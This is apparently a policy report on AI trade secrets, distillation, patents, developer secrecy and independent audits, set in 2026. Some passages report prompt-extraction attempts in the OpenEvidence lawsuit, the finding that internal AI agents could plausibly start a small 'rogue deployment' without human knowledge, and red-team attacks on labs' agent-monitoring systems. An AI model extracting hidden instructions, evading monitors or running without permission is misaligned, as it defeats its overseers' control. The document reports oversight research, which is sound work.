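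On 8 September, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory accusing six companies of malicious distillation: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of it (ABC News, *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*, 2026). China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and attributed the country's progress to its own work. Its commerce ministry called distillation a neutral technique that American companies also use, and threatened to retaliate if the United States acted against Chinese developers (Chen and Li, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, 2026).

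The commerce ministry's point about American companies has some support. Elon Musk testified in a lawsuit against OpenAI that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models, and said that using other AI systems to validate one's own was standard practice. But the ministry's reply doesn't address the allegation of fraudulent accounts. Evidence from outside the American companies and agencies also suggests that distillation is common in China. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters found that Chinese organisations were using the output of American models to train competing ones in increasingly sophisticated ways.

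By mid-October, the US government had still not put the accused developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed organisations, according to Zhou (2026) in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. It had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation either. Defences built by the companies whose models are being distilled may have had more effect. Anthropic said in October that its new safeguards cut the data distillers could collect by 90% to 99% while blocking fewer than 0.1% of harmless requests.

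A month later, The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reported that these defences and new American limits on computing power were delaying Chinese models, including Z.ai's GLM-5.5. The two causes are hard to separate. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported that Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. If the defences hold, controlling access will have reduced the profit American developers lose to distillation, without help from patents or trade secret law.

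### When is a secret too easy to discover?

Trade secret law does not protect information that competitors can readily ascertain by proper means. If one competitor spends a year reverse engineering a secret, the owner can still sue another who steals it. But if anyone could work it out in an afternoon, the information is not a trade secret, and the owner can't use trade secret law even against a thief.

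Better tools can therefore remove protection from a secret that is already decades old. Patents do not have this weakness, since later tools cannot make them obvious. Bloomberg Law gives the example of aerial photography. In 1970, a federal appeals court found that hiring a photographer to fly over a factory under construction might be an improper way to learn its layout. Online maps have since made much of that information easy for anyone to find. John Marsh, a trade secrets lawyer, thinks AI will do the same for customer lists.

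Courts will have to decide which AI tools to consider when they judge whether information is too easy to discover to count as a secret. Avery Williams, another lawyer, told Bloomberg Law that information would be hard to defend as a secret if "a guy coding in his basement using Claude" could find it, but that a team of scientists with a model specially adapted to the task would be "a totally different story". Patent examiners face much the same problem when they decide which tools an ordinary researcher has. If both legal tests came to include access to a powerful public model, some inventions would become too obvious to patent and too easy to discover to protect as secrets.

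An AI system might also use patterns in public information to reconstruct a secret it has never seen. Troutman Pepper Locke's *The Secret Formula* (2025) suggests that a court could treat this as lawful reverse engineering, provided the user did nothing improper.

### Is mass querying improper?

The closest precedent for distillation is *Compulife Software v. Newman*, a case about life insurance quotes. The defendants used a bot to collect more than 43 million quotes in four days from a public website. A federal appeals court reasoned in 2020 that the public had permission to look up as many quotes as a human could, but that using a bot to collect far more "may well be" improper. According to Mondaq, a court could easily apply the same reasoning to distillation. The appeals court ruled against the defendants in 2024, but added that collecting data automatically can be "perfectly legitimate".

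The comparison is imperfect because Compulife's secret was its database, and each quote gave the defendants another piece of it, whereas an AI model's answers are not pieces of its training recipe or its weights. To win, a developer might have to persuade a court that the secret is everything the model has learned, and that selling access to the model did not disclose it.

Terms of use might help developers protect their secrets. OpenAI forbids customers from using its models' output to develop competing frontier models, and Anthropic has similar restrictions. A developer can sue for breach of contract whether or not courts treat breaking such terms as improper under trade secret law. But a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. An article on Mondaq describes a hypothetical start-up that builds a product on a free model without knowing that someone else distilled it from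 a frontier model. The start-up has broken no agreement, and its liability under trade secret law would depend on whether it knew, or had reason to know, where the model came from.

In the Chinese cases, a court may not have to decide whether mass querying is itself improper. Congress listed misrepresentation as an improper means, so proof of fake accounts could be enough if the developer also showed that the copier had acquired a trade secret. The developer might still struggle to prove how the copier used the answers. As Musk's testimony suggests, a company can say that it used them to check its own model, not to train it.

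### What *OpenEvidence v. Pathway* left open

Lawyers hoped that one American lawsuit would settle some of these questions. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which sells an AI system that answers doctors' medical questions, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical, over attempts to obtain the system's prompt. According to the complaint, Pathway gained access with a healthcare provider's identification number, and its co-founder added requests for the prompt to ordinary medical questions.

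Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it had obtained nothing and was only comparing products (Beck Reed Riden, *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law*). Perko's *Defending the Algorithm™* adds that Pathway defended querying a public interface as lawful reverse engineering. The court never ruled on these arguments. Doximity, another competitor, bought Pathway, and OpenEvidence dropped the case in October 2025. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) notes that OpenEvidence could sue again and planned to pursue the allegations in a separate case against Doximity.

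That case will not answer the main question either. The defendants argued that a system prompt cannot be secret if anyone can get it by asking. OpenEvidence responded by dropping its trade secret claims, according to Steptoe, but its contract claims survived a second motion to dismiss. In a third lawsuit, OpenEvidence accused Veracity Health of asking more than 600 carefully chosen questions to build an imitation of its system, which is much closer to distillation. OpenEvidence did not claim trade secret theft in that suit, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that the companies settled.

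The three lawsuits produced no decision on whether a system prompt can be a trade secret, or whether tricking a model into revealing one is improper, but OpenEvidence's choices suggest that a contract claim is the safer one to bring. According to Weil, Gotshal & Manges, if users can get in with an identification number that is easy to find, a defendant will argue that access was not restricted. The firm expects courts to ask more of companies that offer AI systems to the public, such as testing whether users can extract hidden instructions and keeping records of what users ask. It also warns that companies could spend too much on guarding information and too little on producing it.

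### Which secrets does AI expose?

AI makes a secret easier to discover mainly when competitors can study something that contains it or depends on it.

| Secret | How a competitor could get it or match it | Does AI make this easier? |
|---|---|---|
| How a visible product feature works | Use the product and write similar software | Yes |
| Code installed on customers' devices | Analyse the compiled program | Probably |
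| System prompt | Persuade the model to reveal it | Yes, because the model itself can give it away |
| A model's abilities | Distillation | Yes, unless the developer limits access |
| Weights | Break into the developer's systems or recruit an insider | Not by studying the product, though AI helps hackers |
| Training recipe and failed experiments | Hire staff, steal files or repeat the research | Not by studying the product, though AI speeds up research |

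Firms have the most reason to return to patents for the secrets in the first two rows. A competitor can discover these secrets from the product, and the owner can inspect the competitor's product for signs of infringement. A system prompt is just as exposed, but it is easy to rewrite and a poor subject for a patent.

Weights and training recipes stay on the developer's servers. Customers see only the model's answers, and even a very large number of answers can't fully reveal how the developer chose its data or which experiments failed. For these secrets, h depends mostly on security and on people. AI has made hacking easier. Anthropic reports that individuals now run hacking campaigns against several victims at once, which would have taken a team of specialists a year earlier.

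Employees can also leave with secrets in their heads, and the law gives developers only limited help. In 2026, a federal judge in California dismissed xAI's trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI, which had hired eight former xAI employees. The judge reasoned that asking new recruits about their past work does not amount to encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff*.

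A competitor may also find the same training method through its own research, which AI is making faster. Anthropic says Alibaba distilled Claude and also used it to study model architectures and build training environments. Kultti and colleagues showed that a firm that expects others to reach the same idea has a reason to patent it first, even if the patent is weak. AI could therefore lead developers to defensively patent some training methods while keeping secret the details that make those methods work well.

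## Did frontier developers ever depend on patents, and how secretive are they now?

Weaker patents can push frontier developers into secrecy only if the developers relied on patents in the first place. Google and Microsoft own many AI patents and are still applying for more, so they are not moving away from patents. Neither are OpenAI and Anthropic, which have never owned many and grew very large without them.

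### What have they patented?

Some analysts count patent applications, while others count patent families, which are groups of filings that protect the same invention in different countries. Axios' *Patents for AI agents accelerate* (2026) reports figures from the data company IFI Claims on US applications in 2025. *Accelerating GenAI patenting activity*, from WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, counts generative AI families published between 2014 and 2025. PatentVest's *What Is OpenAI Actually Patenting?* (2026) examines every patent that OpenAI owned in July 2026 and also looks at Anthropic's.

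| Company | US applications on AI, 2025 | Patent families |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 671 | 1,083 on generative AI |
| Microsoft | 585 | 865 on generative AI |
| OpenAI | 27 | 69 on all subjects, including 49 it filed itself |
| Anthropic | 7 | About 17 on all subjects, including about one it filed itself |

DeepSeek and xAI applied for no AI patents in 2025. Google's patenting is speeding up, with 640 of its 1,083 patent families dating from 2024 or 2025.

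The smaller portfolios are hard to measure exactly. WIPO credits OpenAI with 35 filings in late 2025, whereas GreyB's *OpenAI Patents* lists 140 patents worldwide, probably because it counts each country's filing separately. Lumenci, another patent analysis firm, finds 61 patents for Anthropic in eight jurisdictions. Most applications stay confidential for 18 months, so these counts miss many recent ones. Even by the highest count, OpenAI is far behind Google.

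OpenAI filed no patent applications before mid-2022. According to PatentVest, its older patents came from two companies it bought in 2024, the chip designer Rain Neuromorphics and the database company Rockset. Its own applications mostly cover products. It filed one on Canvas, a writing tool, three days before launching it, and four on video generation the day before it announced Sora. That timing makes sense because customers and competitors can see how such features work once they launch, and in Europe an inventor generally has to apply before the invention becomes public.

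PatentVest goes slightly too far in concluding that none of OpenAI's patents covers a model's architecture, its main training recipe or the methods that make it behave as intended. Its own table includes a group of six patents and applications on training, scaling and safety. Another patent describes how to train a model to operate a computer. One model learns, from a small set of videos labelled by people, which clicks and keystrokes caused each change on the screen. It then labels a much larger collection of internet videos, and a second model learns from those to use a computer. This is a training method, but it teaches only one skill and would not tell a competitor how to build a frontier model.

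Anthropic bought nearly all of its patents, and the oldest came from IBM. The one that PatentVest attributes to Anthropic's own staff covers an agent that uses a computer. By contrast, Google's DeepMind has tried to patent training methods, including the one in *Ex parte Desjardins*.

### Patents for defence

A company may want patents even if it never intends to stop anyone from using its inventions. Large technology companies collect patents so that they can countersue anyone who sues them, according to *Who owns artificial intelligence?* (Calvin and Leung, 2020), a working paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI). In 2013, a Google patent lawyer compared this practice to "mutually assured destruction". Google, Amazon and Facebook held many software patents, yet they asked the Supreme Court in the *Alice* case to make abstract ones harder to get.

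Companies that hold patents to deter lawsuits have less to fear from weaker patents. Their threat of a countersuit becomes less convincing, but so does the threat of the lawsuits they want to deter. The model of a firm's choice leaves this out because it includes only a patent's value in keeping competitors out.

OpenAI has promised to use its patents only for defence. This is narrower than its position when it started as a non-profit in 2015, when it said it would share any patents "with the world" (LexisNexis, *Content Generating AI*, 2024). The current promise dates from 11 October 2024 and still allows OpenAI to countersue, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Patent Pledge Hints at Broader Infringement Suit Strategy* (2024). It does not protect anyone who threatens a claim against OpenAI, helps someone else to bring one, or engages "in activities that harm us or our users" (OpenAI, *Our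 approach to patents*, 2025).

The last exception could cover a great deal, because OpenAI does not define harm and a successful competitor arguably harms it. The law firm MBHB argues in *OpenAI’s patent licensing “promise” is not what it seems* (2024) that the exceptions make the promise much weaker than it appears. The law professor Shubha Ghosh says in Syracuse University College of Law's *Professor Shubha Ghosh Discusses OpenAI’s Recent Patent Pledge* that it is also unclear whether a court would enforce the promise. Ghosh adds that OpenAI can still sue over trade secrets, copyright and breach of contract, which probably matter more to a company with so few patents.

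Anthropic instead co-founded a patent-sharing group, the Shared AI License Foundation (SAIL), in April 2026 with Meta, Microsoft, IBM and the drug company Genentech. Members pay $25,000 a year and may use one another's patents on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which companies build AI products. The licence also covers supporting software and training methods, but not hardware, user interfaces or specialised applications.

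Anthropic gains access to far more patents through SAIL than it contributes. Scherer (2026) reports in *Foundational AI patent commons may add fuel to race for market leadership* that IBM owns about 60% of the qualifying patents, Microsoft about 32% and Anthropic 0.3%. OpenAI, Google's parent Alphabet, Nvidia and xAI had not joined at that point. The patents that members share are already public or soon will be, so SAIL reduces the risk of lawsuits without revealing anyone's secrets.

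### When inventions go out of date quickly

A frontier developer has another reason not to patent a training method: the method may be obsolete before the patent is granted. Suppose an invention earns 100 a year, the discount rate is 10% and the discovery rate is 5%, as in the base case, but something better replaces inventions at a rate of 50% a year. Inventions then stay useful for two years on average, and secrecy is worth 100/0.65, or about 154.

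Now suppose the firm applies for a patent, which the patent office publishes after 18 months and grants after two years. Even if the patent is perfect (s = 1), the firm's profit comes in stages:

- Before publication, the firm relies on secrecy, which is worth 100 × (1 − e^(−0.65 × 1.5)) / 0.65, or about 96.
- In the six months between publication and grant, rivals can read the application and copy the invention, so the firm earns nothing extra.
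- From the grant until the patent expires, the firm earns 100 × (e^(−0.6 × 2) − e^(−0.6 × 20)) / 0.6, or about 50.

The total is about 146, less than secrecy alone yields. Secrecy is therefore the better choice however strong the patent is, and weakening patents further would not change that. About two-thirds of the 146 comes from the period when the application is still confidential. When the first US renewal fee falls due, three and a half years after the grant, there is only about a 6% chance that anyone still wants the invention.

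The result depends on how long patent offices take. If the office grants and publishes the patent after one year, the year of secrecy is worth about 74 and a perfect patent adds about 91. The total of 165 is more than secrecy alone is worth, and the firm should apply if it expects s to be above about 0.88. IPKat's *OpenAI's large language model (LLM) patents* (2024) found that OpenAI was asking for greatly accelerated grants, which can otherwise take three to five years. Speed is even more valuable for a visible product feature, because the feature stops being secret on the day it launches.

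A Texas lawsuit shows how fast AI methods can lose their value. CreateAI, once a pioneer of self-driving trucks, accused Bot Auto, a company founded by its former chief executive, of using its trade secrets. *What happens to a trade secret when technology moves on?* (Brown, 2026) reports that these included a detailed system for labelling road images. CreateAI's trucks relied on several convolutional neural networks, an older type of image-recognition model. To train the networks, workers had to identify objects and hazards in pictures from thousands of miles of driving.

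Bot Auto used a single transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, which needed far less labelling by hand. CreateAI pointed out that both companies sorted some things into "red" and "green" classes. The appeals court decided in September 2026 that this general similarity did not show that Bot Auto had taken CreateAI's much more detailed system, which was of little use for Bot Auto's technology anyway. A different technology had made CreateAI's secret less valuable without anyone having to uncover it, and would have reduced the value of a patent on the labelling system in the same way.

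The ruling does not mean that an outdated secret loses its legal protection. The court was only reviewing a judge's refusal of a temporary injunction, and it also relied on other grounds. For example, CreateAI had shown investors where its trucks' sensors were, so their arrangement was not secret. Some of the evidence that the two technologies were incompatible came from CreateAI's former chief executive, who now works for Bot Auto and had an interest in the answer.

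### From publication to secrecy

Frontier developers have given up open publication much more than patents. Calvin and Leung found in 2020 that companies routinely presented their research at conferences and released their code, partly to recruit researchers, who wanted to publish, and partly to attract customers to their cloud services. Even Apple, famous for secrecy, started to let its machine learning researchers publish in 2017. OpenAI published its method of training models on human feedback and its research on how models improve with size, without patenting either. Both are now prior art, so nobody can patent them.

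OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, in March 2023, marked a clear change. The company described the model's test results but withheld its size, architecture, training data, training method and the amount of computation used, citing competition and safety.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities compile, gives a broader picture. It awards companies up to 100 points for disclosing specific facts about how they build models, what the models can do and how people use them. The average was 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and about 41 in 2025. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, list how much each company's score changed in the last year, and Aigazine's *IBM hits 95 on AI transparency index while industry average drops* gives the 2025 scores:

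| Company | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 47 | 41 |
| OpenAI | 49 | 35 |
| Meta | 60 | 31 |

The scores exaggerate the decline. In 2025, the researchers made several of the tests harder and added new ones. They also scored four companies for the first time, and some did very badly, such as xAI with 14. The 2024 scores had been unusually high because companies disclosed new information in reports they wrote for the index. In 2025, only 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to write one, down from 74%. Anthropic did not, so the researchers collected its public information themselves.

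But some companies did become more secretive. Wan and colleagues found that several no longer disclosed facts they had published before. In Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Google and OpenAI scored zero for basic information about their models, such as size and architecture. Companies in general disclosed least about training data, computing power and their models' effects on the economy.

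### What developers still release

The strongest evidence against a general move to secrecy is that some developers let anyone download their models' weights. Once released, those weights can never be a trade secret again. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) ranks the leading models of September 2026 by overall ability. The top four were closed and the next four were open, and open models were about four months behind on average. Over the summer, a major American laboratory had resumed releasing weights, and the US government had considered banning open models but decided against it. OpenAI signed an open letter supporting open weights, alongside Microsoft, Nvidia, IBM and Meta, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI加入，签署支持AI开源模型发展公开信组织增至35家* (2026).

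Open weights reveal a model's architecture and let researchers study the model directly, but they don't reveal how the developer made it. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none came with full details of the training data. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta have all released weights, yet all three scored in the bottom half of the transparency index. A company can therefore release a model and still keep secret the methods it will use to make the next one.

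Developers of closed models also publish some figures voluntarily. In November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* that its median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices. On 4 December, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10^26 operations, and that outside estimates were typically too high. He also reported how well Anthropic's models predict text, using a measure that OpenAI had suggested as a basis for agreed limits on AI.

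These disclosures are useful to anyone trying to regulate AI by the amount of computation used, and publishing them does the companies little harm. A competitor cannot learn from an upper limit for "most" models how much computation any particular model needed, or how Anthropic used it so efficiently. The companies also chose which figures to publish and when, so such disclosures are a poor substitute for regular reporting.

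### Lawsuits over secrets

Companies that rely on secrecy have to sue when they think somebody has taken a secret. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *In AI Race, Trade Secret Suits Become Popular Safeguard* attribute the growing number of these suits to fierce competition for engineers and the relative lack of other legal protection for AI. The lack of other protection gives some support to the idea that weak patents lead companies to rely on secrecy. But competition for engineers would lead to suits however strong patents were, because engineers who change jobs take much of what they know with them.

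The most prominent dispute is between Apple and OpenAI. In July 2026, Apple accused former senior employees of an elaborate plan to recruit its staff for OpenAI's hardware projects, according to World IP Review's *5 things to know about Apple’s trade secrets suit against OpenAI*. By late August, Apple was fighting an attempt to derail the lawsuit, and a hearing was expected in October, according to World IP Review's *Apple doubles down on OpenAI trade secrets fight*. The case is about devices, which Apple also patents heavily, so it does not indicate that a company has replaced patents with trade secrets.

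xAI's failed lawsuit against OpenAI was closer to the subject of frontier models. If other courts are as reluctant to treat recruitment as theft, developers will have more reason to limit what each employee knows.

### Three predictions from 2020

Calvin and Leung described three ways AI companies might handle their inventions. Companies could continue to do open research and hold patents mainly for defence. A wave of patent lawsuits could make them secretive. Or they could avoid lawsuits by sharing their patents in a pool. Calvin and Leung offered these as illustrations rather than forecasts, and thought the actual outcome might combine them.

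It has, though in a way they did not describe. In their second scenario, secrecy follows from lawsuits, because a company stops publishing when a competitor might patent the next step first or use a published paper as proof of patent infringement. Frontier developers have become secretive without a wave of patent lawsuits between them. OpenAI does face patent claims, but not from another frontier developer. *OpenAI Sued Over AI Patents Covering Retrieval, Personalization and Content Generation* (Quinn, 2026) reports that Many Worlds 2T Innovations sued it in September over five AI patents.

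SAIL closely resembles the third scenario. The law firm CMS thinks it is the first patent pool for models of this kind, although members pay no royalties (*Patent Licensing for AI Foundation Models*, 2026). SAIL's founders worry about patents reaching companies that make no products and only sue, according to ip fray's *IBM, Meta, Microsoft, Anthropic among founders of first-ever patent licensing group* (2026). Such a company does not fear a countersuit, because it sells nothing that could infringe a patent.

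Calvin and Leung also hoped that pools might encourage responsible behaviour. Members could refuse to license their patents for autonomous weapons, for example, or admit only companies that met certain ethical standards. SAIL restricts its licence by type of technology instead. A safety-minded developer also can't impose conditions on others if, like Anthropic, it owns few of the patents they need.

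### Why did developers become secretive?

The timing counts against weak patents as the main cause of developers' secrecy. *Alice* weakened software patents in 2014, yet AI companies were still publishing freely six years later. Calvin and Leung cited *Alice* as a reason to expect open research to continue, since weaker patents reduced the threat of lawsuits. OpenAI withheld the details of GPT-4 in 2023, two years before *Recentive* made patents on applied machine learning more doubtful.

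Commercial value fits the timing better. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, showed how much money a leading model could earn. In the model of how firms choose to handle an invention, the invention's value has little effect on whether they prefer a patent or a secret, but a large effect on whether they give it away. Publishing a method improves a company's reputation and may make hiring easier. Those benefits may outweigh a small lead over competitors, but not a lead worth billions of dollars.

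Legal risk better explains secrecy about training data. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle claims over pirated books, and publishing a list of sources makes it easier for copyright owners to sue. Stronger patents would not reduce this secrecy, because a patent application seldom has to include the dataset.

Security and misuse are good reasons to protect weights and the details of safeguards. A thief who obtains a closed model's weights can remove its protections against misuse, even if the developer has a patent. These reasons are less convincing for other facts, such as how much electricity a company used to train a model, because it is hard to see how criminals would benefit from knowing them. Developers can also cite safety when their real concern is competition, and outsiders usually cannot tell which motive came first. Hiding a model's reasoning to prevent distillation makes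 the motive even harder to identify, because it protects both the developer's profits and its safeguards.

Companies that sell mainly to other businesses scored much higher on average than the rest on the 2025 transparency index, with IBM scoring 95. Business customers may insist on knowing what they are buying, which would push these companies to disclose more. But these companies are also less involved in the race to build the most capable models, so they may have fewer valuable secrets.

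Weak patents could still matter alongside these other motives. Once training methods became valuable, developers needed to protect them, and patents were a poor alternative to secrecy because they are slow to arrive and hard to enforce. With stronger patents, developers might have published a few more methods, but Google's record suggests the effect would have been small. Google applied for almost 100 times as many AI patents in the United States as Anthropic did in 2025, but it scored five points lower on the transparency index.

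## What does secrecy do to outside audits?

An audit can give outsiders some knowledge of a model that its developer does not want to describe publicly. Trade secret law allows this as long as the auditor promises confidentiality. A developer could therefore let an auditor see everything while publishing very little.

Secrecy can weaken an audit in two ways. If the developer withholds evidence from the auditor, the auditor may reach the wrong conclusion. If the developer lets the auditor see the evidence but not publish it, nobody else can check the conclusion, even if it is right.

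### What an auditor can see

The simplest way to test a model from outside is to send it questions and read its answers. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that this is not enough, because an auditor who finds no dangerous answers may have asked the wrong questions. An auditor with access to the model's weights can calculate which changes to a question bring the model closer to a harmful answer, which usually works better than guessing. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly so that it stops refusing requests. If it then gives expert help with a dangerous task, the refusals were hiding an ability it already had.

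| Kind of access | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The model's answers to chosen questions | Measure how the model behaves on those questions |
| White-box | The weights and internal calculations, with permission to retrain the model | Search for failures efficiently and uncover abilities that refusals hide |
| Outside-the-box | Code, documents, training data and the developer's own test results | Check how the developer reached its conclusions |
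| Embedded | Continuing access close to an employee's, including conversations with staff | Follow training and safety decisions as they happen |

The first three rows follow Casper and colleagues, who also proposed technical, physical and legal safeguards against leaks. The last, embedded evaluation, became common in discussions of AI policy only in 2026. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training, verify that the company keeps its safety commitments and report incidents. Anthropic added that there were no standards yet for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

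An auditor can have one kind of access without another. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, spent part of 2026 examining how fast Anthropic was improving its models. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR saw internal data that outsiders never see, but did not try the unreleased models or ask to. Anthropic could also decline individual requests for information.

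Short visits with good access can still be productive. METR's *Updates* page lists two exercises in 2026, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, in which outsiders spent three weeks attacking the systems the company uses to monitor its own AI agents. The outsiders found new weaknesses both times. An outsider with only a customer account could hardly have tested these systems, because they monitor what the models do inside the company.

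No auditor had a general right to such access. In September, Ruberry (2026) reported in *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. A voluntary audit depends on the developer's consent even when the auditor works for a government.

### From approving reports to redacting them

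METR's earlier agreements with AI companies sometimes required it to submit a report for approval. A company with approval rights can block a whole report, whereas a company with redaction rights can only remove confidential material. In 2026, evaluators and developers moved some of their agreements from approval towards redaction.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes a pilot in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the unedited text of the models' reasoning. The companies also shared non-public information about how they used and monitored AI. METR wanted to know whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents plausibly could start a small one, but could not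 make it robust against serious attempts to stop it.

None of the four companies could veto the report, and METR sent them a draft a week before publication as a courtesy. But each could redact or anonymise any non-public information about itself. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it acknowledged was subjective. A company could also leave the pilot at any point before it approved the release of its information, and readers would not have known that it had taken part. A company with something embarrassing to hide would have had the most reason to leave.

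METR depends on good relationships with the companies, and said this affected the design of the pilot and how readily it challenged redactions. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its main question. It stands by its conclusions. The disclosure matters because readers can't learn from redaction notices about claims METR chose not to make.

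In September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI made stronger promises. Anthropic's Dario Amodei committed the company to giving a team of embedded evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access like an employee's. He compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks, and said the evaluators should be able to publish their main findings "without editorial control". OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar pledge about access on 12 September, and OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence".

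In private, however, both companies sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared that findings would reveal trade secrets. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) attributes this account to two people familiar with the negotiations. The companies also feared that evaluators would take confidential information to competitors. The negotiators discussed having employees observe the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time.

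On 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI still wanted strict control over what outside evaluators publish, but Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed by 8 October (Stan (2026), in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*). Anthropic said that evaluators it had worked with before already chose their own methods, findings and what to publish. It kept a right to review and approve reports from new firms while those firms learned how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removed secret details, and that evaluators could disclose large cuts.

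Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team employee-like access, and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. According to Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, the team had six members, and Anthropic could not veto what they published about the safety of its models. But Anthropic also said it could not make all safety-relevant information public, because some could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power and training, was commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" rather than the information itself.

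OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces much of what they announced. METR would look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for successful behaviour. Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive their developers, would send six people for four months to assess whether models could secretly work against OpenAI. The other two were Transluce and Goodfire, and Goodfire's findings were mainly for OpenAI's own researchers.

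Apollo's published terms with OpenAI are unusually specific. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. It can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

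OpenAI presented the agreements as the first phase of its embedded evaluations. Mowshowitz welcomed them and the choice of evaluators, but thought the agreements fell short of Altman's September pledge because each evaluator would get only the access its own assessment needed.

| Arrangement in 2026 | What the evaluator could see | What the company could keep out | What the evaluator could say about it |
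|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot at four companies | Internal models, their full reasoning and non-public information | Any non-public information about itself | Redactions that METR judged highly relevant |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | Internal data and interviews, without direct use of unreleased models | Any non-public information | Whether Anthropic redacted anything, and whether findings depended on it |
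| Apollo's assessment of OpenAI | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff | Confidential information, and staff accounts that nobody confirms | How redactions and refusals to confirm affect its conclusions |

Across these agreements, the companies gave up more control over conclusions than over evidence.

### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR tested that arrangement by studying how much AI is speeding up the development of better AI, a question that interests both regulators and competitors. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on training, staffing and the use of AI inside the company. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica,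 2026) adds that they saw staff surveys and performance data for unreleased models.

Anthropic also told them when each model became available to most of its employees. An outsider who knows only the release dates cannot tell how long a company had been using a model to help build the next one. Brinsa reports that the access exceeded METR's expectations.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. The estimate relied on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

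When METR included models from other developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR offered two explanations, according to Bot Mutiny. Anthropic's earlier scores may have understated its models' abilities, which would make the later growth look faster than it was. Or Anthropic may tune its models to the tests less than its competitors do.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be about 1.2 times the old rate. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, but much less sure of the 80% figure. Researchers told METR that AI could not yet make the most important contributions to training without human help, though they saw "signs of life".

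Readers could see these estimates but little of the evidence behind them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. The redacted material included important intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

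Stronger patents would not have made this material public, because a patent application doesn't have to include a company's estimate of how quickly its research is improving or what might slow it down. A competitor could use that information to decide where to invest, but a government would need much the same information to judge how soon AI might improve itself without human direction.

METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. It could also say that Anthropic had used its redaction rights and that important findings depended on the redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, although some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

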